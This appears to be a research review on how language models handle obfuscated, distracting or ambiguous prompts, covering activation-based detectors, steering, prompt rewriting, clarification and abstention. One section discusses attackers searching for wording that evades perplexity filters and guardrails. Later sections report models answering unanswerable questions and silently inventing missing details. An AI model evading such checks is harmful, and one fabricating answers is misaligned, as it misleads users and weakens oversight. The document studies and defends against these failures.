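A separate model can judge the prompt in one short call. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes a typical instruction to give the probability that a question is ambiguous because its entities, references to events or expected type of answer are unclear.

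An accurate judge would give a low score to many obfuscated prompts, such as the coin-flipping problem with the fact about cats, because they are not ambiguous. To detect them, the judge would have to be told to look for irrelevant material, disordered facts or roundabout descriptions. The judge is also a language model, so the same wording may confuse it.

Judges often disagree about ambiguity too. *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) had three models check 1,690 benchmark questions for ambiguity or underspecification. Of these questions, 42.1% were flagged by at least one model, but only 5.3% by all three. The number of models that flagged a question had practically no correlation with the size or direction of the change in GPT-5.4's accuracy when irrelevant text was added.

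The judges saw the questions but not the irrelevant text, so that result suggests only that unclear questions are no more vulnerable to irrelevant text than clear ones. A judge that saw the whole prompt could probably notice 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words.

### Predicting errors from internal activations

A detector that can read a model's activations may be able to predict an error before the model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations at the last token of each question and then checked whether the model answered correctly. They averaged the activations for correctly answered questions (μ₁) and for wrongly answered ones (μ₀). A new question with activations h gets the score

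(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the midpoint between the two averages.

A higher score means that the activations are more like those for questions the model got right.

The score takes little compute to calculate, and 160 example questions were enough for fairly good results. A probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities, famous people and Olympic medals, where it did better than the models' stated confidence and classifiers given only the question's text. But it performed close to chance on the GSM8K maths problems. The questions were also plainly worded, so the results don't show whether the probe would detect that a rewording had made a question harder for the model.

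Troublesome prompts may be easier to recognise once the model has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe applied 48 tokens into a model's reasoning predicted, with a ROC AUC of 0.758, whether the eventual answer would be correct. The test covered 412 responses in which the model had not yet stated an answer. Only 45 were wrong, so the figure is uncertain.

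### The Extraneous Load Score

The Extraneous Load Score, or ELS, from Gupta and colleagues also uses activations, but it estimates how much difficulty the presentation adds instead of whether the answer will be wrong. The model processes the prompt once, without writing an answer, and a program calculates 30 features of its activations:

- Five describe magnitude, the average size of the activations.
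- Eleven describe sparsity and spread, including whether a few activations are much larger than the rest and how many independent directions they vary in.
- Twelve describe stability, or how much the average activation changes from one layer to the next.
- Two describe alignment, the similarity between the average activation for the surrounding material and that for the final question.

The program calculates these for different parts of the prompt and different groups of layers. None of them measures length directly.

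A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. Each language model needs its own network, because the same presentation can affect two models differently.

The training data are matched pairs of prompts from CogLoadBench. For example, a prompt containing only Amy's sum might be labelled 0, and its partner, which contains the same sum among nine others, labelled 1. Because the target problem is the same in both, the network can't tell them apart by learning which problems are hard. Gupta and colleagues tested each network on problems that were not in its training data in any version.

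The table gives the ROC AUC for separating the two kinds of prompt, averaged over five models. Entropy here is the model's average uncertainty about each token as it writes its answer. The hidden-state probe uses the activations at the last token of the question.

| Change to the prompt | Length | Entropy | Hidden-state probe | ELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 1.000 | 0.492 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
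| Similar instead of dissimilar distractors | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| A secondary task | 0.787 | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled sentences | 0.500 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| A detail left to infer | 0.487 | 0.545 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

ELS has a clear advantage for similar distractors and a smaller one for missing details. Counting tokens works just as well for more distractors, and the simpler probe works just as well for a secondary task or shuffled sentences. ELS also uses a more flexible classifier than the probe and processes the whole prompt, so the 30 features may not be responsible for all of its improvement over the probe.

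ELS does worst at detecting a missing detail. This matters most in practice because leaving out a name caused the largest loss of accuracy on the contextual chains.

### How well the score transfers

A useful detector has to work on prompts unlike those in its training data. When Gupta and colleagues trained ELS on two types of problem and tested it on the third, its ROC AUC was 0.805 with contextual reasoning held out, 0.761 with maths and 0.708 with analogies. When they trained it on all three types, its ROC AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95.

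ELS did worse on kinds of obfuscation it had not been trained on. With one kind left out of training, it still detected extra distractors (0.989) and, less reliably, shuffled sentences (0.754). It scored only 0.579 for similar distractors and slightly below chance for missing details and secondary tasks. Adding four matched pairs of the omitted kind raised the average over all five kinds from 0.650 to 0.850.

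Most of that improvement came from prompts with secondary tasks, where the score rose from 0.458 to 0.971. The extra task in these prompts is one of three fixed blocks of text, such as an instruction to remember "TIGER, RED, JULY", so the network may have learned to recognise those blocks rather than the general effect of doing two things at once. The score for prompts with missing details improved much less, reaching only 0.697 after 128 pairs.

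ELS separates presentation from intrinsic difficulty fairly well. Harder analogies lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 0.8%, but ELS fell only slightly, by about 6% of the usual gap between plain and altered prompts. Gupta and colleagues wanted this from a measure of extraneous load, but it also means that an answer can't be trusted just because the score is low.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a version of the score to predict the loss of accuracy. Given two kinds of change, it correctly predicted which would lower accuracy more in 86.8% of cases, compared with 70.6% for the original score. These predictions concern averages over many prompts, so they don't show how well the trained version would predict an error on a single prompt.

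Like activation patching, ELS requires access to the model's activations. It also requires marking where the surrounding material ends and the question begins. Learning the score for a new collection of documents takes relatively little data. With 25 to 50 base examples from the contracts or research papers, ELS ordered 92% to 94% of matched pairs correctly. But a user's prompt arrives without a plain version to compare it with, so a running system needs a fixed threshold, which is a harder test than ordering pairs.

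### Steering away from high load

Gupta and colleagues also used the score to change how a model processes a prompt. They found a direction w, of length 1, in which the activations h tend to move as the predicted loss of accuracy rises. While the model read the surrounding material, they replaced h with

h + α(h · w)w, where α is negative,

and then restored its original length. This weakens the part of the activations associated with high load without changing the prompt or retraining the model.

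Steering raised F1 by an average of 0.42 points across 12 combinations of model, dataset and type of change. Steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03 points. The gain may be real, but it is tiny compared with the average of 26.9 points that the four models lost when 49 random extracts were added to the contract questions. The largest gain in any combination was 1.76 points, and steering in a random direction raised F1 by 1.33 points in that same combination. Steering is not yet very useful as a defence, although the average gain is some evidence that the score is related to what goes wrong inside the model.

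### Why most flags may be false alarms

When obfuscated prompts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more plain prompts than obfuscated ones. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 prompts a service receives are obfuscated, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 180 obfuscated prompts and 490 plain ones.

| | Obfuscated | Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
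| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged prompts, or 27%, are obfuscated. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%. If 20% of the prompts were obfuscated instead of 2%, the same detector would flag 1,800 obfuscated prompts and 400 plain ones, and 82% of its flags would be right.

A high ROC AUC can hide this problem because it doesn't depend on how common obfuscated prompts are. It also doesn't measure how many the detector catches at a given false-alarm rate. If the scores of plain and obfuscated prompts follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% with 5% false alarms requires an AUC of about 0.98. At that false-alarm rate, ELS would catch about 65% of prompts with similar distractors, where its AUC is 0.924, and only 19% of those with missing details, where its AUC is 0.705.

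One of the classifiers that Zizzo and colleagues trained shows the effect in real data. On familiar datasets, where 16% of the prompts were malicious, 97.8% of its flags were correct. On unfamiliar datasets, where only 3.5% of the prompts were malicious, the share of correct flags fell to 53.3%. The false-alarm rate also rose, from about 0.4% to 2.9%, but that alone would have lowered the share only to about 86%. Most of the remaining drop came from malicious prompts being rarer.

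Many flagged prompts would have been answered correctly anyway. If obfuscation lowers accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, as Akimitsu's irrelevant passage did on average, it causes only about 22 extra errors among the 180 obfuscated prompts that the detector catches. Suppose the system rewrites all 670 flagged prompts and this prevents all 22 errors. If rewriting also changes the answers to 5% of the 490 plain prompts from right to wrong, it adds about 25 errors, so the total number of errors rises slightly.

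A designer should therefore measure the detector's false alarms on real traffic, then set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do. A quick second check of the prompt may be worthwhile even if three in four flags are wrong, but refusing to answer would need much stronger evidence.

### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that people write their prompts without trying to avoid the detector. An attacker can look for wording that causes an error and gets a low score. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* describes this for perplexity. When the search also favoured fluent text, the attacks could almost always pass the filter that scored whole prompts, but only 20% passed the one that scored short windows. Favouring fluency also made the attacks less successful, so a detector that attackers can evade may still make their work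 harder.

Vassilev argues that this contest has no end and offers a mathematical proof that some prompts will evade any set of guardrails, but the proof doesn't seem to establish this. It shows that a guardrail can't verify a certain fact about the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, which is different from whether the prompt breaks a policy. No prompt would evade a guardrail that blocked everything, though such a guardrail would be useless. Vassilev also advises defenders to keep looking for new prompts that get through and to update the guardrail to cover them. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, and it applies equally to obfuscated questions.

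A detector's score on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will work against an attacker. The tester should search for new prompts that both evade the detector and lower the model's accuracy, state the number of attempts, and repeat the search after each update. Hiding the detector's score from users gives only limited protection, because an attacker can still tell which prompts were flagged if the system responds to them in a visible way, such as by asking for clarification.

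## Rewriting the prompt as a plain question

A system can have a model restate a flagged prompt more plainly before the same model or another one answers it. The question about Martin Sheen's eldest offspring illustrates this.

1. Extract the question. Only one part of the prompt asks for anything: "in what nation did Martin Sheen's eldest offspring first draw breath".
2. Drop what is irrelevant. The father's artistic career and the saint who shares the name have no bearing on a birthplace.
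3. Resolve the descriptions. To "first draw breath" is to be born, and Sheen's eldest child is Emilio Estevez.
4. Restate the result: "In which country was Emilio Estevez born?"
5. Check the meaning. The new question still asks for a country, still concerns the eldest child and adds no facts. If it failed this check, the system would go back to the original prompt.
6. Answer the new question: the United States.

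Resolving the descriptions is risky because it takes knowledge as well as careful reading. If the rewriter confuses the generations and writes "In which country was Martin Sheen's father born?", the answering model will reply "Spain", which answers the rewritten question correctly but not the user's. A model that sees only the rewrite can't detect the mistake. A rewriter that is unsure who the eldest child is should keep that description and simplify the rest.

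### Two methods from 2023

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had Meta's Llama 2 70B copy out only the useful parts of a prompt and then answer from the copy. In one test, users added a hesitant opinion to a trivia question. One user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp, and the model agreed. After the rewriting step removed the suggestion, the model correctly answered Keanu Reeves. Accuracy on the test rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored when the prompts contained no opinions.

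The method also helped with maths problems to which Shi and colleagues had added an irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Megan has five pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds ten, which gives her 25. The model answered 328 when the added sentence said that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The rewrite left that sentence out, and the model answered 25. The method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on problems where the added sentence was on the same topic as the rest.

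A designer has to decide whether the answering model should see the original prompt along with the rewritten question. In the trivia test, showing it both lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 74.5%, apparently because the opinion in the original could still sway it. But if the model sees only the rewritten question, it lacks any necessary detail that the rewriter dropped.

In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took nearly the opposite approach and had the model expand the question. They started with the question "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes took an "even month" to mean one with an even number of days. When they told GPT-4, in a single prompt, to rephrase and expand the question and then respond, its accuracy on such questions rose from 58.1% to 84.0%, and its average over ten tasks rose from 65.0%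 to 89.8%.

Clearer questions may not explain all of that gain, because the prompt also made GPT-4 write more before answering. One of the largest improvements, from 21.4% to 86.8%, was on a task with little ambiguity to remove, joining the last letters of four names. In a two-step version, one model rephrased the question and a second answered it using both the original and the rephrased wording. Weaker models gained less from rephrasing questions themselves, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 13B did slightly worse on one task about sports.

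### The result on Humanity's Last Exam

A rewriter may need facts that the prompt doesn't contain. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) supplied them as background text from which a model had removed the answer. They used chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam that experts had matched with published evidence. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, used the background text to rewrite each question. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then answered the rewritten questions without seeing that text and scored 37.2%, compared with 13.9% on the original questions.

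The main reason for doubt is that the rewriter saw the correct answer. Its prompt contained the question, the answer and the background text, with repeated instructions not to reveal the answer. A deployed system wouldn't have the correct answer to give the rewriter, so the 23-point gain doesn't show how much rewriting would help in practice.

Majurski and Matuszek used a judge model to rate how much each question gave away its answer, and discarded any rewrite rated higher than its original. They also discarded rewrites that had drifted too far from the original question or answer. These filters should catch a rewrite that states the answer or makes it obvious, but the answer can still influence a rewrite in subtler ways.

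One of their examples probably shows this. The original question asks what kind of lasers use crystals of zinc sulfide, and the rewrite asks which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. The background text says that the crystals are used in lasers but doesn't mention a wavelength, so the focus on the spectrum most likely came from the answer. The rewrite doesn't state the answer, but it rules out other reasonable replies, such as naming a type of laser by its design. This is a sensible way to repair a vague exam question, but a system that doesn't know the answer would have to guess which meaning the user intended.

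Only one of their tests appears to have withheld the answer from the model rewriting the question. In that test, the answering model rewrote the question itself, using the same background text, and then answered in the same response. The gain disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering must be separate steps, but the test also took away the answer, which could explain the result instead. Testing a separate rewriter that never sees the answer would show which change mattered.

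The comparison with 13.9% also favors rewriting, because the models got the original questions without the background text. When gpt-5-mini and the other models received the original exam questions with that text, rewriting had no consistent advantage. Across all the benchmarks, most of which test factual recall, rewritten questions beat the original questions with background text by an average of 13.5 points, but the rewriter had seen the answers on these benchmarks too.

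### Tests that withheld the answer

Patients' accounts of an illness are a realistic test because they mix symptoms with worries, family and work. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 cases from medical exam questions and had a model retell each one as a clinician and as two different patients. One patient dwelt on money and work, and the other dwelt on family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. One case has "no hallucinations" in the clinical version and "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in a patient's version. Eight of eleven models correctly answered Pick's disease for the clinical version, but eight of eleven answered Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations, for that patient's version.

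Each model then rewrote the accounts as clinical notes, without seeing the correct answer, and answered from its own notes. For the eleven models that could follow the instructions, average accuracy on the patients' accounts rose from 54.7% to 58.6%. Their average accuracy on the clinical versions, which were already plain, fell from 64.5% to 63.3%.

The gain of 3.9 points is the net result of many changes in both directions. Rewriting corrected 56.8% of the answers that a model had got right in the clinical voice but wrong in a patient's voice. It also made 19.8% of the previously right answers to patients' accounts wrong. Together with the averages, this implies that about 15 in every 100 answers went from wrong to right and about 11 from right to wrong.

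Some of the gain may come from a cleaner question rather than from the notes, because the answering model received the exam's original question sentence, which many of the patients' accounts had reworded. This explains only a small part of the gain, since accuracy still rose by 3.3 points on the 207 cases where both accounts already contained that sentence. However, having the models reason step by step, with no rewriting, raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the patients' accounts and also raised it on the clinical versions.

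Rewriting can help more when the wording is damaged. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark of grade-school maths problems to deter cheating in online exams. A person sees a normal problem, but anyone who copies it into a chatbot also copies the hidden characters. With one hidden character after each visible one, a model receives "the" as six tokens.

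The table shows Qwen3-30B's accuracy, in per cent, by the number of hidden characters after each visible one. Without hidden characters, the model scored 95.6% with reasoning on and 94.1% with reasoning off.

| Prompt | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, no instruction | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning on, told to remove the noise | 72.8 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning off, no instruction | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
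| Reasoning off, told to remove the noise | 66.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning off, one worked example | 78.8 | 20.8 | 8.5 |

With one hidden character and reasoning on, telling the model to remove the noise raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. With reasoning off, adding one worked example raised it from 43.4% to 78.8%. (The paper's text presents 57.5%, 72.8% and 78.8% as one series, but its table shows that the last figure is for the model with reasoning off.) With two or three hidden characters, the model failed on most problems regardless of the prompt.

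The model's success depended heavily on restoring the text correctly. With reasoning off and the instruction in the prompt, it solved 76% of the problems it restored correctly, but only 28% of those it restored with errors or omissions. It restored and solved each problem in one response, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether a separate rewriting step would do better. For this kind of noise, a short program that deletes the hidden characters should use less compute and be more reliable than either way of using the model.

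### Rewrites that add or lose information

The medical rewrites often contained invented details. Of the notes written from patients' accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically about eight years off. The rewriters also added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the account to 29% of the notes for one patient's voice and 19% for the other. Singh and colleagues estimate that each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Gemma 3 12B invented details in 5% of its notes, compared with 39% for Ministral 8B.

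The notes also left out some facts, keeping 96% of those in the clinical versions but only 84% and 81% of those in the two patients' accounts. Much of the accuracy gap that remained after rewriting seems to come from these lost facts.

An automatic check can catch additions more easily than omissions. A program can list every number in the rewrite and reject any that the original doesn't contain or imply. It can't treat every missing number as an error, because a good rewrite should drop Max's 1,000 books. Deciding whether a missing detail matters requires understanding the problem, which the answering model had trouble with.

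Small changes in wording can also do harm, especially if the system uses the rewritten question to search for documents. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, had a small model rewrite 648 questions about personal finance to make them clearer and add relevant context. Search results got worse for 34.7% of the questions and better for 18.8%. These figures measure how high the relevant documents ranked, not how many final answers would change.

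Some of the rewrites changed the question. "How does 'taking over payments' work?" became a question about e-commerce platforms, and the relevant document dropped out of the top ten results. A question about a paper version of the 1099 tax form became one about a particular variant, the 1099-NEC. Other rewrites kept roughly the same meaning but lost a useful word. When one user asked about transferring stock into a retirement account, the rewriter changed "transfer" to "rollover", which doesn't appear in the relevant document.

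Rewriting did better on 50 questions about COVID-19, where results improved for 30 and got worse for 16. These questions used several names for the virus, and the rewriter often replaced them with the one that most documents used. The instruction given to the rewriter also affected the outcome. Results got worse for 23.6% of the financial questions when Kotte told the rewriter to preserve technical terms, names and numbers and add no new constraints, and for 42.4% when the instruction allowed it to expand and clarify.

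*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that searches the internal documents of the ATLAS experiment, a collaboration of about 6,000 people at the CERN physics laboratory. The assistant rewrites questions cautiously by default. Before each search, a small model corrects the spelling and replaces references to earlier messages, such as "it", with what they refer to. A bolder rewriting option is off by default. The team also tried having a model write a hypothetical answer and using that in the search. This found more of the relevant documents but often introduced invented context, so they left it out. The paper gives no error rates for these options, so it provides evidence of what one team found workable but doesn't measure the harm.

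### Rewriting everything or only flagged prompts

Rewriting mainly harms prompts that were already fine, which is a reason to rewrite only the doubtful ones. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between a model's answers to decide which maths problems to rewrite. The model answers a problem twice. If the answers differ, it answers twice more, and if those two also differ, it rewrites the problem and solves the new version once. The rewriter never sees the correct answer.

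They also rewrote every problem to see where rewriting helped. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in per cent, on the original and rewritten problems in three sets.

| Problem set | First two answers agreed | Both pairs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 94.2 → 93.4 | 33.3 → 68.3 |
| Gaokao | 87.3 → 85.8 | 20.0 → 58.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 63.4 → 61.1 | 4.1 → 27.8 |

Rewriting lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points where the first two answers agreed and raised it by 24 to 38 points where both pairs disagreed. Some of the drop came from rewrites that shortened a problem so much that they left out a necessary quantity or condition.

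The large gains warrant caution for three reasons. First, together with the published size of each group, the figures imply that the model solved about 77% of the original Math500 problems, but the main results give 84.4%. Second, the model had to finish each answer within about 8,000 tokens, so restating the problem more simply may have helped partly because fewer solutions were cut off. When the limit was doubled, the full method's lead on Math500 over a majority vote among six answers shrank from 5.2 points to 1.3. Third, the tests used ordinary maths problems, not obfuscated ones.

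The benefit of rewriting only selected prompts depends on how common troublesome prompts are. In Math500, both pairs disagreed on 24% of the problems, and the group figures imply that rewriting every problem would score only about half a point less than rewriting just those. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 prompts, only 200 were obfuscated, and the detector flagged 180 of them along with 490 plain ones.

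Suppose rewriting raises accuracy on obfuscated prompts by 30 percentage points, enough to undo the average loss from named-entity indirection in ObfusQA. The last column shows the drop in accuracy on plain prompts that would cancel this gain.

| Policy | Obfuscated prompts rewritten | Plain prompts rewritten | Right answers gained | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite flagged prompts | 180 | 490 | 54 | 11.0 points |
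| Rewrite everything | 200 | 9,800 | 60 | 0.6 points |

The break-even loss is the number of right answers gained divided by the number of plain prompts rewritten. It is 54 / 490 ≈ 11% for rewriting only the flagged prompts and 60 / 9,800 ≈ 0.6% for rewriting every prompt. If rewriting lowers accuracy on plain prompts by one percentage point, rewriting every prompt loses 98 right answers to gain 60, while rewriting only the flagged prompts loses about five to gain 54.

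A gain of 30 points is optimistic, however. If rewriting had the same effect as in the medical cases, it would add seven correct answers on the 180 obfuscated prompts (a gain of 3.9 points) and remove six on the 490 plain ones (a loss of 1.2 points). The system would get one more correct answer from 670 extra rewriting passes.

A designer could also try to predict which rewrites will do harm. Kotte built such a predictor for the search questions and let it use the number of words each version shared with the relevant documents, which a running system wouldn't know. Its ROC AUC on the financial questions was still only 0.593, and using it to choose between the original and the rewrite was not reliably better than never rewriting. The simpler rule of rewriting only the COVID-19 questions had a slightly higher average score.

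Before turning on rewriting, a designer should therefore test it on the service's own prompts, including some plain ones that the detector flags by mistake. Those may be unusually long or technical, so rewriting could damage them more than it would a typical plain prompt.

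## Reasoning longer, asking the user or declining

A system can also leave a troublesome prompt as it is and change how it responds. If the question is tangled but has one answer, the model may only need to reason for longer, because the prompt already contains everything it needs. If the question is ambiguous, only the user can say which reading they meant, so it makes sense to ask. If nobody could answer the question, the model should decline. The wrong response can make things worse. For example, a model that reasons at length about a problem with a missing number often invents the number.

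### More reasoning for tangled questions

The pseudo-word experiment in *The Illusion of Robustness* also tested whether reasoning protects a model from irrelevant text. On MMLU-Pro, prompting GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its Instability (the average change in accuracy per question) from 4.3 points to 1.3. Its Worst-tail Degradation (the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions) fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, where Worst-tail Degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6. Extra steps are less likely to help a model recall a fact than finish a calculation.

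For GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce Worst-tail Degradation further for either model. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro without pseudo-words and its average number of reasoning tokens per question at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 accuracy (%) | GPT-5.4 tokens | GPT-5.5 accuracy (%) | GPT-5.5 tokens |
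|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 0 | 80.2 | 0 |
| Low | 87.9 | 129 | 89.2 | 130 |
| Medium | 88.8 | 301 | 89.6 | 277 |
| High | 89.5 | 486 | 90.1 | 522 |

Low reasoning effort brought most of the gain in accuracy with about a quarter of the tokens that high effort used, so it is a sensible default for a service that currently runs without reasoning.

When GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, about 62% of the errors that pseudo-words introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation slips, 25% came from applying a wrong rule, and 6% from solving the wrong problem. At high effort the calculation slips largely disappeared, but the other two kinds of error were still common, although the paper gives no counts for them. This makes sense, because a model that has misread a question can check its arithmetic repeatedly and still give the wrong answer. Qu and Gomes traced errors from misleading clauses to the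 planning of the calculation, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch those either.

A high effort setting also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of reasoning. With pseudo-words in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b at high effort used about 20% fewer reasoning tokens (1,631 instead of 2,041), which fits what Rodionov and colleagues found with Shakespeare. GPT-5.4 used about 10% more. Testers should record the reasoning length as well as the effort setting.

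### Training against distractions

Developers who can train the model can also make it practise on distracting prompts. In *Seirênes*, released in May 2026, a single network both solves maths problems and writes misleading hints, with different instructions for each role. For each problem, the training works as follows.

1. The solver attempts the plain problem eight times.
2. The hint writer produces two misleading hints.
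3. The solver attempts the problem eight more times with each hint.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, with or without a hint. Each hint earns a reward equal to the drop in the solver's success rate.

If the solver gets the plain problem right seven times out of eight and the hinted version three times, the reward for the hint is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the solver gets the plain problem right only once, the reward can't exceed 1/8, which steers the hint writer towards problems the solver can normally handle. Once the solver learns to ignore one type of hint, that type no longer gets a reward and the writer has to find another. Hints written in advance helped less than these evolving ones, even when a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote them.

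The training also improved accuracy on plain problems. Across seven sets of difficult maths problems, average accuracy rose from 47.8% to 58.0% for Qwen3-4B, from 13.8% to 22.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 56.7% to 63.9% for Qwen3-30B. Much of this gain came from more practice at maths. With the same training budget, the best ordinary reinforcement learning method tested on each model reached 53.7%, 17.4% and 60.1%, so the misleading hints probably account for about four to six points of the gain.

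The evidence that training helps the model resist other distractors is mixed. The researchers tested the 4B model with distractors that Gemini 3 Flash had written for other benchmarks. After training, the reported loss of accuracy on MMLU almost halved, from 9.4 to 4.9, but on a set of elementary science questions it fell only from 19.0 to 16.2. On school maths problems with irrelevant sentences, it went from 3.0 to 3.1. The lack of improvement there is surprising for a model trained on maths, although there was little loss to remove.

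Three versions of the same model trained with helpful hints lost between 7.5 and 9.1 on MMLU, which suggests that the misleading hints mattered. However, the tests did not include a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

### When models ask for clarification

When a user asks "Who played Annie?", a model cannot work out from reasoning or training which film the user had in mind. Different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. AmbigQA found in 2020 that more than half of the questions in a collection of real search queries were also ambiguous, with several plausible answers.

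In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without seeking clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the models ask even less often.

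Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise when a question is ambiguous but don't show it. This gap exists, but it is probably smaller than it looks. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was just a tendency to use that label. The task also called for a direct answer, which may have made the models less likely to ask questions.

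When models do ask, the question may be useless. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a game in which a model must identify the item a description refers to, and may ask for clarification first. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of cases and Qwen-72B in 24%, but only 42% of Qwen-72B's questions were relevant to the task. The models were also only slightly less confident when they asked than when they had no chance to ask, so asking was a poor sign of doubt.

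Asking the user more questions isn't always better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares models with people following instructions, and finds that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording. The ambiguity usually seemed deliberate, because it kept the conversation efficient. People more often acted first and then asked whether they had done the right thing. Reasoning models asked more clarifying questions than other models.

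A designer can therefore treat asking as a trade-off. Suppose p is the chance that the model's best guess at the meaning is wrong, L is the harm from answering the wrong question, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an interruption, the model should ask whenever the chance that its answer is wrong is above 10%. When a question has only two likely readings, answering both is often better than asking. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Georgia, the model can answer "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state", which takes one line and doesn't require the user to reply.

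Testing this behaviour requires measuring both missed and needless questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, which has a measure for each. Coverage is the share of final answers that the model gave only after obtaining every necessary detail. The redundant questioning rate is the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one more question after it already had every detail. A model that asked about every prompt could score well on coverage, but its needless questions would raise its redundant questioning rate.

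### Missing details

If the user has left out a detail, the model has more choices than asking or declining. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. The last 20 minutes cost $4, so if the initial rate is r dollars a minute, the call costs

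16r + 4 dollars.

A model could give this formula, ask for the initial rate, or say that the problem can't be solved as written. It could also assume a rate and say so, or silently make one up.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, assigned a training reward to each of these five responses. The reward is 1.0 for asking, 0.6 for a formula, 0.3 for declining, −0.3 for a stated assumption and −1.0 for a silent invention. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, then tested it on 274 new problems with missing or conflicting information. It scored 51.7, compared with 8.7 for a version trained only on complete problems and 48.7 for one trained to say "I don't know".

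The three-point lead over the version trained to say "I don't know" is weak evidence that the finer ranking helps, because the benchmark also favours asking the user and giving formulas. A clearer benefit is that the model kept more of its ordinary ability than that version did. On complete school maths problems, it scored 91.5%, against 88.0% for the "I don't know" version and 93.9% for the one trained only on complete problems.

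The ranking is also debatable. Stating an assumption seems better than asking a question when a mistake would do little harm and the user can easily correct it, much as people in the instruction-following task acted first and checked afterwards. Asking would be much safer for a drug dose.

### Why reasoning models answer the unanswerable

Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and sometimes no user is available to supply a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions to test whether models decline to answer in such cases. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

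Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, and none reliably declined to answer unanswerable questions across all the datasets. Size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined about equally often. Two models trained to reason declined 24% less often on average than the versions without that training, even in maths and science. Allowing one of them more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but it declined no more often on one set of unanswerable questions and less often on another. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training models to reason rewards definite answers too strongly.

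Newer models have the same problem in at least one setting. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image. Some instructions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image or could refer to several objects. The models rarely declined, least often when the instruction was ambiguous, and GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning effort.

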